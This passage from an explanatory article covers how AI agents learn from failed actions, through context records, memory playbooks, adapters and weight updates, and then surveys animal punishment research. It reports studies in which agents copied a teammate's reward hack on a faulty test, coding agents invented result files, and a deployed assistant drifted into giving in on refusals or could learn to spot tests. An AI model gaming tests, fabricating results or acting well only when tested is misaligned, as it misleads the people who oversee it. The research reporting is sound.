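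That makes the training before the penalties important. Google DeepMind's informal study *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* found that most of the safety-related traits it examined in Gemini seemed to come from pre-training and from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good examples. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning, seemed to contribute much less. The researchers had expected otherwise, and they warn that the result may not hold for other models or for future versions of Gemini. The result fits how penalties work, since a penalty can only move probability towards things the model might already do. Training on examples of good conduct can make such conduct likely enough for a penalty to bring it out.

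## Does a recorded failure stop an agent repeating it within a task?

A language model working as an agent can also learn from a mistake without further training. The model writes an action, such as a search or a command to edit a file. A program called the harness carries it out, adds the action and its result to the model's context, and prompts the model for its next action. If the action fails, the harness adds the error message. The model's weights don't change during this process, so it can learn only from the record in its context.

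The error message should help, since it is accurate and the model can read it before acting again. But the record also contains the failed action, and a model trained to continue text tends to repeat text already in the record.

### Measuring the effect of the record

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, compared the probability of an action before it failed with its probability after the harness had recorded the failure. The difference is the corrective gain:

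G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, error)

Here a is the failed action, C is the context before the attempt, and π is the model's probability of writing a. The gain is positive if the record made a repeat less likely, as intended, and negative if it made a repeat more likely.

To separate the effect of the action's text from the effect of the error message, Gumaan also recorded the action with a neutral reply that acknowledged it without reporting success or failure. This splits the change into two terms, which add up to −G:

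copying = log π(a | C, a, neutral reply) − log π(a | C)

meaning = log π(a | C, a, error) − log π(a | C, a, neutral reply)

Suppose a language model controls a kitchen robot and has a 1% chance of writing "touch the stove". With that action and a neutral reply in its context, the chance rises to 4%. If a message about the burn replaces the neutral reply, the chance is 2%. The copying term is log 4, or 1.39, and the meaning term is log ½, or −0.69, so the gain is −0.69. The message halves the chance of another burn compared with the neutral reply, but the robot is still twice as likely to touch the stove as it was before the first burn.

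Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights on calls to simulated office tools, such as a calendar and a contact list. To give every model the same failures, Gumaan took correct calls and added mistakes typical of small models, such as a missing argument or a misspelled tool name.

The gain was negative for all six models. Among four candidate calls (the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones), the average probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54. A model that always wrote its most probable token would have reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, up from none before the failure. Copying accounted for 83% of the effect. The correct call also became more likely, because it shares most of its text with the failed one, but the increase was much smaller.

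The error messages had little effect on whether the models repeated a failure. On the office tools, they made a repeat slightly more likely, perhaps because they named the tool and the argument again. In a second test, where three of the models had to repair faulty Python programs, the messages made a repeat slightly less likely. The models therefore used the messages to some extent, but copying had a far larger effect.

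Rewording the message made no measurable difference either, even when the new version named the argument the model should have used. Quoting the failed call in the message made a repeat more likely, and so did a second failure of the same call.

### Why deleting the failure makes repetition worse

If the text of the failed call causes most of the effect, changing that text should help more than changing the message. Gumaan replaced the call with a short description of what had gone wrong, generated by the harness. This removed 76% of the effect. A bare note that the first attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from leaving out the call rather than from the explanation.

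Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights, choose its own actions in 24 office tasks. A run counted as a loop if the model repeated an action and used up all its steps.

| What the harness did after a failure | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier one | Runs that ended in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error message | 31% | 29% | 42% |
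| Also told the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Replaced the call with a description | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Deleted the attempt | 80% | 67% | 33% |
| Kept the call but blocked its exact text | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Used the description and the block | 7% | 4% | 33% |

Deleting the failed attempt so that the agent can retry cleanly, as is commonly recommended, multiplied exact repeats by 2.6. The model always chose its most probable token, so when the harness restored the context that had produced the mistake, the model made the same mistake again. A model that picks its tokens partly at random might write something else on the second try.

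The instruction not to repeat failed calls had no clear effect on repetition. It left the failed call in the context, and in the probability test it did not lower the chance of a repeat. The agent solved more tasks with the instruction, but Gumaan couldn't identify why.

With blocking, the harness instead makes the last token of the failed call impossible whenever the model has written everything before it. This prevents an exact repeat but doesn't show the model what to do instead. In one run, the agent kept making the same faulty call with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument. Neither the block nor the description helped the agent solve more tasks. In 18% of its actions, the model wrote ordinary prose where the harness required a call, and preventing repeats can't fix that.

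### Mistakes the model was already likely to make

In the table, the exact repeat rate was 31% for agents with a record of the failure and 80% for agents without one, although the first study's probability test suggested that recording a failure makes a repeat more likely. Gumaan (2026) suggests in *Feedback That Backfires in Games* that the results differ because the mistakes did. Gumaan wrote the mistakes used in the probability test, and the models would probably never have made most of them, whereas an agent acting for itself makes the mistakes it is inclined to make.

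The second study tested eight small models on Connect Four, Othello and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The earlier result mostly held when the mistakes were made by altering a correct move or picking a failing one at random. The record made illegal moves more likely on average, though only four of the eight models showed a clear effect overall and one showed the opposite. There was no clear effect on legal but losing moves.

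The record made the model less likely to repeat mistakes that it had ranked among its top three moves, so Gumaan compared moves by how probable they had been before the attempt. The table shows how often each kind of failed move would be the model's first choice.

| Probability before the attempt | Before | After a record with the move | After a description without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
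| Above 30% | 91% | 38% | 60% |

Writing the move into the context seems to pull its probability towards a middle level, raising it if the move was very unlikely and lowering it if the move was a favourite. Gumaan had not planned this analysis, and some of the pattern would appear with any change of context. But the description also changed the context, and it preserved much more of the model's original preference.

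So these models do learn something from the record about their own likely mistakes, though they would still repeat 38% of them. The result also suggests that the description helps less than it first appeared to, because it works best on mistakes the model wouldn't have made anyway. When two of the models played whole games with the ordinary record, 72% of their failed moves exactly repeated an earlier failure. The share was 75% with the description and 94% after a clean retry. Blocking nearly eliminated exact repeats, but the models made other illegal moves instead.

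Gumaan followed one model, OLMo 2, through its stages of training and found that a record of failed moves made the model more likely to repeat them even before it had learned to follow instructions. Direct preference optimisation removed most of this effect by weakening the copying, but it did not make the error messages more effective.

### What happens in larger models

Gumaan's models are very small by current standards, and the first study found a weaker effect in larger ones. As the SmolLM2 models grew from 135 million to 1.7 billion weights, the copying term fell from 21.7 to 16.1, then 11.7, while the meaning term stayed between 2.2 and 2.5. The larger models were less prone to copy a failed call but no better at using the error message. A line fitted through all six models reaches zero gain at about 38 billion weights, but that point ranges from 20 to 79 billion depending on which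 model is left out, and Gumaan doesn't trust it as a prediction.

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion weights and often found the opposite fault, where a model did not retry a call after a temporary failure such as a dropped connection. Retrying was the right response, but five of the first six models they tested did so in at most 37% of cases, and one of the five never did. These models had apparently learned from the error to stop. The sixth, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, nearly always retried, even after errors that retrying could not fix.

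The position of the error message strongly affected whether Qwen3 with 8 billion weights retried after a temporary failure. It never retried when the message appeared as the tool's output, but it retried every time when the researchers removed the failed exchange and restated the same error as a note in the user's turn.

But removing the failed exchange could also do harm. With the ordinary record, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights correctly stopped after 95% of permanent errors. It stopped after only 2% when the researchers deleted the failed exchange and added an advice note to the original request. When they kept the exchange and put the same note in a new turn after it, the model always stopped. The best treatment varied from model to model.

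In a small practical test, Woo and colleagues gave a coding agent six tasks that needed data from a service that refused access. With the ordinary record, the agent contacted the service an average of 7.7 times per task with one model and 3.8 times with another. It invented a result file in a third of runs with the first model and half with the second. With the kept exchange and the added note, it made one request in each of the 12 runs, reported the problem and invented nothing.

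Past mistakes can also make large models less accurate when no error message is present. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked models to keep a running total while new numbers arrived over many turns. They replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even for models with more than 200 billion weights. This effect might contribute to the loop between two bugs that Sutskever described, but nobody has tested this.

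Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning never referred back to those answers, which protected them from their old mistakes but also meant they weren't learning from them. Removing the history helped the models that didn't reason first. This may have worked here because each turn brought a new number, so deleting the history didn't return the model to the situation where it had made the mistake.

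Tests of stronger commercial models measure how often agents recover from errors, which differs from corrective gain. In *LH-Bench* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro turned designs into working software and recovered from about 70% of their 590 errors. They recovered from more than 85% of errors that came with precise messages from programming tools, but only 17% of those with ambiguous signals about configuration. Such models may use clear messages much better than Gumaan's models did, although the errors with clear messages may also have been easier to fix. *ComplexMCP* (2026) found that GPT-5 often abandoned a task after a temporary error, much as the smaller open models did.

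An agent also has to notice that something went wrong. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), six models recognised the problem in 91.3% of trials where a tool reported an error. When the tool returned a wrong value in the right format, they recognised the problem in 58.8% of trials and reported problems that didn't exist in 26.8%.

Noticing repetition doesn't guarantee success either. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) built a monitor that warned coding agents when they were stuck. One agent ran the same search three times, received a reminder and switched to running tests. Agents made a real change after 62% to 91% of justified warnings about unproductive strategies, depending on the set-up, but fixed about as many bugs overall as they did without the monitor.

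### When a teammate's cheating is rejected

Agents that work in teams can read about each other's failures as well as their own. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that any correct program would fail. Vaid told them not to write code just to pass that test and to report any task they couldn't complete. Most of the 17 experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

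When the agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submitted code, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting or penalising a cheat only partly deterred other agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. In another, cheating fell from 96% to 68% when the record stated that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised its author.

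Vaid proposes two explanations. The first is that agents may take an accepted cheat as permission. When agents working alone read only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who saw an empty record without that sentence. The second is that a cheat shows agents how to pass a test that every honest solution fails. Agents can still see that method after the cheat is rejected, even though they no longer have permission to use it.

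Gumaan's and Vaid's results may have a common cause. In both, an action in the context made similar actions more likely, and a negative verdict only partly cancelled the effect. But this is an inference, because neither researcher tested for a shared mechanism, and the behaviour differs in important ways. Gumaan measured exact repeats of a call that had achieved nothing, whereas in Vaid's first experiment every agent that cheated wrote its own code, and the cheat passed the test.

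Warnings from honest teammates worked better than rejection if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. When an unlabelled record contained one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated if they received no warning, 12 cheated after one warning and 2 after two. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where its context included an accepted cheat, so a bad example doesn't lead every model to cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain this.

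A bad example could also affect how agents handled the next problem. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat received a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared, at 39% against 32%.

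## Do lessons from failure last across tasks?

An agent can use the lesson of a failure in later tasks only if the lesson is recorded in external memory or changes the agent's weights. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues report that memory features are already widely used, for instance in chatbots that recall earlier conversations, while systems that change their own weights after release are still a research topic.

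Weights are kept fixed partly because updating them is expensive. *Learning on the Job* (2026) points out that every update risks catastrophic forgetting and requires training equipment and a new round of safety tests. A written note avoids most of these problems.

### How a failure becomes a rule

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) gives a made-up example from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. An agent has to heat an egg and put it on the dining table. Its memory holds three failed attempts at similar tasks. In one, it tried to heat a tomato without picking it up. In another, it put a potato on the table before heating it. In the third, it searched the cupboards for the microwave until it ran out of steps.

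The system finds these records by converting each task description into a list of numbers and picking the past tasks whose lists are most similar. A language model then reads the three failures and one success and writes rules, each with a reason, such as "Do NOT heat <object> unless you are holding it". The system puts these rules in the agent's context before the agent starts on the egg.

Many systems write such rules once and keep them in a file called a playbook. In the ACE method, a language model attempts the task in one call, diagnoses what went wrong in a second, and edits the playbook in a third.

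Rules of this kind can help a great deal, especially when the feedback includes the correct solution. In *Learning on the Job*, an agent that was told only whether it had succeeded or failed reached 1.6 times the success rate of an agent with a fixed store of information. When it was also given the correct solution after each failure, it reached 2.6 times the other agent's rate and solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the other agent never solved.

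But the rules don't stop similar mistakes from coming back. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeepEdu-F*, followed an agent through 500 financial problems while it wrote lessons from its failures. It failed 142 times, and 115 of those failures were followed by at least one related failure. More than half were followed by five or more.

The rules may still have helped, despite these figures. The researchers counted two failures as related if a program rated their written diagnoses as similar enough, but diagnoses of problems from a single test may resemble each other even when the failures are unrelated. The researchers also didn't run the agent without a playbook, so nobody knows how many failures the rules prevented.

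A playbook can also grow until it makes an agent worse at its task. On a financial labelling task, Nguyen and colleagues let an agent add rules but never change or remove them. After 150 training steps, it labelled 57% of new cases correctly. After 1,000 steps, the playbook had 919 entries and about 147,000 tokens, and accuracy had fallen to 7%. By then, 72% of the agent's responses contained no final answer that the scoring program could find, so the agent had largely stopped following the task's instructions. To fix this, the researchers let the agent revise, merge and delete rules, and showed it earlier confirmed failures when it diagnosed a new one. On the financial problems, this raised accuracy from 70.0% to 80.5%.

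### How a wrong rule can return

A bad rule may come back after it is deleted. Suppose a robot burns itself on a stove whose light is on and writes the rule "a stove is safe when its light is off". It follows the rule for weeks and happens to touch only cold stoves. Its owner notices the mistake and deletes the rule. But the robot's records still show it touching unlit stoves without harm, so a language model that extracts lessons from those records may well write the same rule again. Wang and colleagues call this "error reproduction".

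Their remedy is to keep the records instead of the rules. For each new task, the agent either reads the relevant records directly or has a language model write advice from them, which the system discards afterwards. They compared this with other kinds of memory in simulated housework, online shopping and school science, using three open models. The table shows the average success rate on new tasks across all nine combinations of model and task type.

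| What the agent kept | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Rules | 49.0% |
| Records and rules | 49.3% |
| Records | 53.5% |
| Records, with temporary advice for each task | 59.9% |

Stored rules alone beat no memory in all nine combinations, so the paper's title is too sweeping. But raw records usually worked better than rules, and some systems with stored rules did worse than the same model without memory. On the science tasks, Llama 4 Scout succeeded 9.4% of the time without memory and 7.2% with both records and rules. With ExpeL, an earlier method that stores lessons from experience, the same model's success rate on housework fell from 29.3% to 7.2%.

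Wang and colleagues also tested a version of their method that stored the advice for later tasks instead of discarding it. Llama's success rate on housework fell from 54.7% to 26.7%. Qwen3-Coder-Next, which was much better at the housework to begin with, fell only from 96.0% to 92.7%.

This shows that keeping advice can hurt, but not that the cycle is the reason. The paper's appendix gives direct evidence for the cycle, but it is weak. The researchers flagged a stored rule as harmful if agents did at least five percentage points worse on tasks where they retrieved it than on other tasks. In most of the six settings, rules derived from attempts made with a flagged rule in the context were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest difference was 55 percentage points.

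But a rule might be flagged because agents retrieve it for hard tasks. Rules derived from those attempts would probably come up on hard tasks too, so the pattern would appear even if no error had passed from one rule to the next. Wang and colleagues say they have not checked these totals against the original logs, and they don't give the number of rules in each group. They describe the result as an association and don't claim that one rule caused another.

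They ran a more controlled test of a wrong rule's immediate effect. An agent attempted 30 tasks with deliberately wrong rules, with useful rules and with no rules. It succeeded on 20% of the tasks with wrong rules, 23% with none and 40% with useful ones. Wrong rules led to only about one fewer success than no rules, so in this test they hurt far less than useful rules helped.

### Why lessons from failure are conditional

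Even a correct rule can do harm if the agent sees it at the wrong time. "If repeated searches find nothing, broaden the search" is good advice when searches keep failing. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an online shopping agent that had several rules like this in its context. The agent found a product that matched the request, but kept comparing alternatives and never bought anything.

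Lessons from success often describe steps worth following on most tasks of the same kind, but a lesson from failure applies only when that failure is happening or about to happen. Nobody can know at the start of a task whether it will. If the lesson from failure is always in the context, the agent has to decide at every step whether it applies, and may decide wrongly each time.

Ji and colleagues tested this by removing the lessons about failure from an ACE playbook. The average reward on new shopping tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.335 to 0.391. In another experiment, the agent could already request anything in the playbook when it needed it. When the researchers also put the full playbook in its context, the reward fell from 0.364 to 0.296.

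Their own system, Sentry, hides the playbook from the agent. A monitor checks the agent's last five steps for problems such as a loop or a claim that doesn't match what the agent has seen. If it finds one, it shows the agent up to five lessons about that kind of failure. It then watches the next ten steps and saves a new lesson only if the agent appears to have recovered. The monitor isn't told whether the task succeeded, so it judges recovery from the agent's behaviour. Human reviewers agreed with its judgement in 82% of the cases they checked.

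With a small Qwen model, Sentry raised the average shopping reward from 0.170 to 0.468, while the best rival system that intervenes during a task reached 0.264. On a set of real software bugs, Sentry raised the share the agent fixed from 20% to 30%. Sentry and ACE together worked better than either alone, which suggests that general advice and lessons from failure complement each other.

To measure the effect of an intervention more directly, the researchers took 200 moments when Sentry had intervened and continued each one twice, once with its help and once without. The agent recovered in 60.5% of cases with help and 33.5% without. Its final score was higher with help in 74 cases, lower in 25 and the same in 101. The help included a diagnosis and general instructions as well as stored lessons, so the lessons may account for only part of the improvement.

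Sentry gives advice only after it detects a failure. That works for a fruitless search, which wastes a few steps, but it would not help the robot at the stove, because the advice would come after the burn.

### Storing a lesson in extra weights

A lesson can also go into weights without changing the model's original ones. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026), an agent that fails a task reviews what it did, works out a lesson and writes up to 24 short examples of how to behave instead. The system then trains a small add-on, called an adapter, on those examples. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapter changes it to

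W + BA

where A and B are two much smaller tables. W and A stay fixed, and training adjusts only B, which starts at zero so that a new adapter has no effect. Each adapter adds about 0.02% to the size of the model and takes about a minute and a half to train once the examples are ready.

The method, Self-Direction, saves each adapter in a library with a description of the task it came from. When the agent later fails a similar task, the system loads the adapter with the best-matching description and the agent tries again. Each lesson has its own adapter, so learning a new lesson cannot overwrite an old one.

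Kansal and colleagues collected 185 tasks that their agent had failed and had it try each one three more times. The table shows how many tasks it solved all three times, compared with an agent that only retried.

| | Tasks | Retrying | Self-Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research questions (GAIA) | 101 | 6.9% | 19.8% |
| Work in a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench) | 44 | 13.6% | 15.9% |
| Office work with tools (Claw-Eval) | 40 | 12.5% | 20.0% |
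| All | 185 | 9.7% | 18.9% |

The number of tasks nearly doubled, from 18 to 35. Most of the gain came from the research questions, and only one task came from the terminal tasks. Lessons that worked once were also more likely to keep working. Of the tasks the agent with lessons solved the first time, it solved 67% on both later occasions, compared with 43% for the agent that retried. Still, it failed at least once on four out of five of the tasks it had previously got wrong, even though it had a lesson for each.

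In normal use, the original model always makes the first attempt, and the system loads an adapter only if that attempt fails. This protects the model's existing skills, because a lesson can't interfere with a task the model can already do. But it also means the agent may repeat the old mistake before it gets the lesson, as with Sentry.

Some lessons carried over to new tasks. Kansal and colleagues trained 28 adapters on easy research questions and used them on 86 harder ones. The success rate rose from 40.7% to 51.2%, while a plain second attempt raised it only to 43%. But with the wrong adapter, the agent did worse than with none. Whether a lesson about a stove would help with a kettle would therefore depend on a program that chooses an adapter by comparing task descriptions, and that program may have only the words "stove" and "kettle" to compare.

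On the research questions, adapters did about 10 percentage points better than putting the same reflections in the agent's context. They also leave the context free for other things. But an adapter works only with the model it was made for, while a different model can use a written lesson, and a person can read it and check it for errors.

### Changing the model itself

To make a lesson part of a model, developers have to change its main weights without damaging what it already knows. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained some versions to imitate given answers (supervised fine-tuning) and others by reinforcement learning. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept far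 more of their old skills.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones. The researchers measured this with a quantity called the KL divergence:

KL = Σ π₀(y) log [ π₀(y) / π(y) ]

π₀(y) is the original model's probability for answer y, π(y) is the probability after training, and the sum covers all possible answers. In one experiment, a network was given a handwritten digit and had to output any even number if the digit was even. Suppose it starts with the probabilities in the first column below. Both trained versions are right 98% of the time, but the second has moved twice as far from the starting probabilities.

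| Answer to an even digit | Before training | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.784 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.196 | 0.96 |
| Any odd number | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 1.27 | 2.58 |

Reinforcement learning tends to lead to the first version because it strengthens right answers the model already gives. Fine-tuning leads to the second if whoever wrote the examples happened to label every even digit "8".

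Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether penalties for wrong answers, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks, protect old skills. They compared four methods on the science questions. Two trained the model on its own answers and two on answers from elsewhere, and one method in each pair also penalized wrong answers. The two that used the model's own answers preserved more of its old skills, whether or not they penalized wrong ones. In the digit experiment, fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when it used the correct labels closest to the network's existing outputs.

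These results come from fairly small models learning one new task at a time, and the researchers don't know why a larger move causes more forgetting. They measured general skills such as coding and common-sense reasoning, not whether a model still avoids a harm. The Pong agent that kept relearning to avoid a catastrophe was also trained on its own behaviour, so training this way doesn't guarantee that avoidance will last.

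*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) studies a longer series of updates, in which Qwen3 models learned twenty facts one after another. Varied examples of a fact helped the models use it in new questions more than repeating one example. When a model stopped using an earlier fact, its probabilities sometimes still showed a trace of it, so a lesson that seems lost may partly remain.

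A system that learns from its users also has to decide which feedback should change it. One user's request for a shorter answer shouldn't make every later answer short. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) describes a method that splits feedback into parts and sorts them into changes to the model's default behaviour, changes that apply only under certain conditions, and comments the model should not learn to follow. Sentry addresses the same problem in a playbook, but with this method a mistake would end up in the model's weights.

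*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) reports that a model edited its own weights without any training. The researchers gave a Qwen model with 27 billion weights its graded answers to mathematics problems and a way to read and change its weights. The model could test an edit by running problems with and without it, but the researchers blocked gradient descent. The model found that many of its answers ran out of space before reaching a conclusion. In an early session, it compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers, identified a direction in which they differed, and slightly weakened that direction in one layer.

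In a later series of eight sessions, the model withdrew its edit in five because its tests didn't support the change. The best of the three edits it submitted raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Smaller models in the same family either made no edit or made edits that broke them. One with 9 billion weights submitted a change that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

Of these systems, this one comes closest to what Tworek wants, a model that updates its own knowledge after failing. But each session restarted from the original weights, and each new edit replaced the previous one, so the lessons didn't build up. The model also corrected a general habit of going on too long, which shows up in thousands of answers, and that is a different task from learning from a single burn. Fan and colleagues recommend that people test every version a model makes of itself, for safety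 as well as performance, and approve it before anyone uses it.

### When the tested system is no longer the one in use

That recommendation reflects a wider objection to systems that keep learning. Developers and government institutes test a model before release on the assumption that users will get the same model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of an imaginary programming assistant, CodeBot, which refuses to write malicious software when testers ask for it. After release, CodeBot updates its weights according to what satisfies its users. Some users object when it refuses a request, most of them with a legitimate reason. CodeBot gradually learns to give in when people object, so the test result no longer describes its behavior, even though nobody has attacked it.

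Its knowledge could also drift, for example if it learned how to exploit security flaws from researchers who were trying to fix them. Side effects can be hard to foresee. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that talked about goblins more often after its developers rewarded it for a "Nerdy" personality.

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to repeat the tests after every update if every user's copy changes often and in its own way. They propose letting a system learn from many simulated histories before release, to see what it might turn into, and then monitoring released copies for signs that they are becoming harmful. Under continual testing, a system that learns from everything could also learn to recognise tests and behave well only in them.

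The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a system may drift before someone has to test it again, and keeping a log of what it learns. Such a limit needs a good measure of drift. In the digit experiment, the change in the network's answers predicted forgetting much better than the size of the change in its weights did, so a limit on weight changes alone could miss serious forgetting.

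Keeping a model's weights fixed doesn't remove the problem either. The agent whose accuracy fell from 57% to 7% had the same weights throughout, and only its playbook changed. A playbook is easier to correct than a model's main weights, from which nobody can yet reliably remove a harmful pattern, because a person can simply delete a bad entry. But the records of what the agent did under the bad rule stay in its memory unless someone deletes them too.

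## How animals learn from punishment

A toddler burned once on the stove may then avoid the kettle too. But rats often keep doing something that hurts them, or stop only in the place where it hurt, and many people do no better in a simple computer game. Whether the learner avoids further harm depends largely on what it connects the harm with.

### Three lessons from one shock

Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and a psychologist then starts giving it electric shocks. In Pavlovian fear conditioning, a light comes on before each shock, and the shocks come regardless of what the rat does. The rat learns to fear the light, and typically freezes and stops pressing when it sees it. In punishment, pressing the lever causes the shock, and the rat learns to press less. In avoidance learning, a form of negative reinforcement, pressing prevents a shock that would otherwise come, and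 the rat learns to press more.

Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally (2018), in *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment*, distinguish these arrangements by two probabilities, that of a shock if the rat presses and that of a shock if it doesn't. The difference between them measures the contingency between pressing and shock:

ΔP = P(shock | press) − P(shock | no press)

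If a shock follows 20% of presses and never comes otherwise, ΔP is 0.2 and the rat can learn from punishment. If shocks come only when the rat fails to press, ΔP is negative and the rat can learn avoidance. If ΔP is 0, pressing doesn't change the chance of a shock, and the rat can learn only which signals or places are dangerous.

A rat that presses a lever less after being shocked may have learned that pressing causes shocks, or it may just be afraid of the corner where the lever is. To find out, researchers often add a second, safe lever. Fear reduces pressing on both levers, while punishment reduces it only on the lever that causes the shock. A stricter test uses a single bar that the rat can push left or right, with shocks for only one direction, so that both actions happen in the same place.

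Most experiments produce a mixture of the two. Fear accounts for much of the early effect, then fades as the rat presses less and gets fewer shocks. A signal between the press and the shock, such as a tone, can also slow the rat in learning that pressing caused the shock, because the signal predicts the shock better than the press does.

### Does punishment wear off?

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed that satisfying outcomes strengthen the behaviour that led to them and unpleasant outcomes weaken it. He called this the law of effect. In the early 1930s he dropped the claim about unpleasant outcomes. *Outline of a Theory of Punishment* (Estes, 1967) explains that, under Thorndike's revised law, a reward strengthens a response directly, while a punishment only makes behaviour more variable. But most of the evidence came from very mild punishments, usually just an indication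 that an answer was wrong.

William Estes tested electric shocks instead, in experiments published in 1944. He trained rats to press a lever for food, then stopped the food and, for 40 minutes, gave some of them shocks for pressing. These rats soon pressed much less. Over the next four days, with neither food nor shocks, the unpunished rats gradually gave up pressing, while the punished rats' pressing partly recovered. Punished rats with one hour of food training came to press as much as the unpunished rats, and those with five hours came to press more. The extra training may explain that last difference, because the unpunished rats had only one hour.

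Estes suspected that the shocks had mainly taught the rats to fear the box. He punished two more groups for ten minutes, then put one group back in the box for two hours, without the lever, to get used to it again. When he returned the lever, that group resumed pressing much sooner than the other. Shocks unrelated to pressing also suppressed it for about as long as punishment did.

Many psychologists concluded that punishment works only for a while. B. F. Skinner, who had obtained similar results with a slap on the paw, left punishment out of the ideal society in his novel *Walden Two*. In *Punishment* (1964), Solomon dismissed such conclusions as "unscientific legends" and pointed out that the result depends on the strength of the shock. As the shock rises from about 0.1 to 4 milliamperes, animals go from only noticing it to stopping the punished behavior for a time, then to reducing it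 partially but lastingly, and finally to stopping for good. In *Punishment Inhibits an Instrumental Response in Hooded Rats* (1962), punished rats did not press the lever for two weeks, and only one of four resumed pressing when made hungrier.

Even if the effects of punishment were temporary, that wouldn't show that punishment is weaker than reward, because the effect of food wears off too, as it did in Estes's unpunished rats when the food stopped. In *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment*, Shahan, Sutton and colleagues (2023) re-examined Estes's result with three groups of rats and attributed most of the changes in pressing to the unpleasant shocks starting or stopping. They argue that psychologists saw an asymmetry between reward and punishment only because they assumed that rewards strengthen behaviour directly.

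### What makes punishment effective

In an influential 1966 review, Nathan Azrin and William Holz identified eight variables that affect how well punishment works. According to *Timeout from Reinforcement* (Hackenberg and Defulio, 2007), these variables include how intense the punishment is, how soon and how regularly it follows the act, and whether the animal has an unpunished way to get what it wants.

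Even a short delay makes punishment less effective. In *Delay of punishment highlights differential vulnerability to developing addiction-like behavior*, rats worked for sweet food that came with electric shocks. They made about 22 responses when the shock was immediate and about 48 when it came six seconds later. With a 12-second delay, they accepted shocks about eight times as strong as with no delay. Punishment that starts mild and slowly gets harsher also works less well than punishment that is harsh from the start, because animals get used to it.

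Even mild punishment can have a lasting effect when the animal has an alternative to the punished behavior. Solomon describes an experiment in which animals learned one route to food, stopped using it after they were punished, and then found food by a new route. They never took the old route again. In most of the experiments where the effect of punishment wore off, the animals had no alternative and had to risk a shock or go hungry. Solomon also mentions puppies that were swatted with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded for eating pellets. When only horsemeat was available, they would starve to death rather than eat it.

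Whether something works as a punishment depends on the learner and the setting. Hackenberg and Defulio describe a child whose tantrums became more frequent when they led to time-outs, because the child could use the time for self-stimulation. Solomon notes that a toy snake frightens monkeys but not rats. The effect of a shock can also depend on its timing. A cat shocked while eating may become too frightened to eat, while a cat that has learned that a shock means food is coming may start eating within five seconds of one.

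### Why one bad meal can be enough

Animals learn much faster from some harms than from shocks, but only about certain causes. John Garcia and Robert Koelling showed this in *Relation of Cue to Consequence in Avoidance Learning* (1966). They gave rats flavoured water and arranged for each lick to set off a flash of light and a click. Some of the rats then became ill from X-rays or a toxin, and others received electric shocks. When the researchers later tested the flavour separately from the light and click, the rats that had been ill avoided only the flavour, while those that had been shocked avoided only the light and click.

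Both groups had experienced the same flavour, light and noise before the harm, so timing alone can't explain what they learned. They seem predisposed to connect illness with taste, and pain with sights and sounds. Garcia and Koelling's rats had several training sessions, but later experiments found that a single pairing of a new taste with illness can be enough, even when the illness starts hours later. The rats in the sweet-food experiment learned less from a shock that came six seconds late.

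Taste aversion is the best case for the idea that animals learn from one bad experience, but it is a narrow one. Rats learn quickly about poisoned food because they already treat taste as the likely cause of illness. They would not have learned from the same illness if a flash of light had come before it instead.

### The puzzle of avoidance

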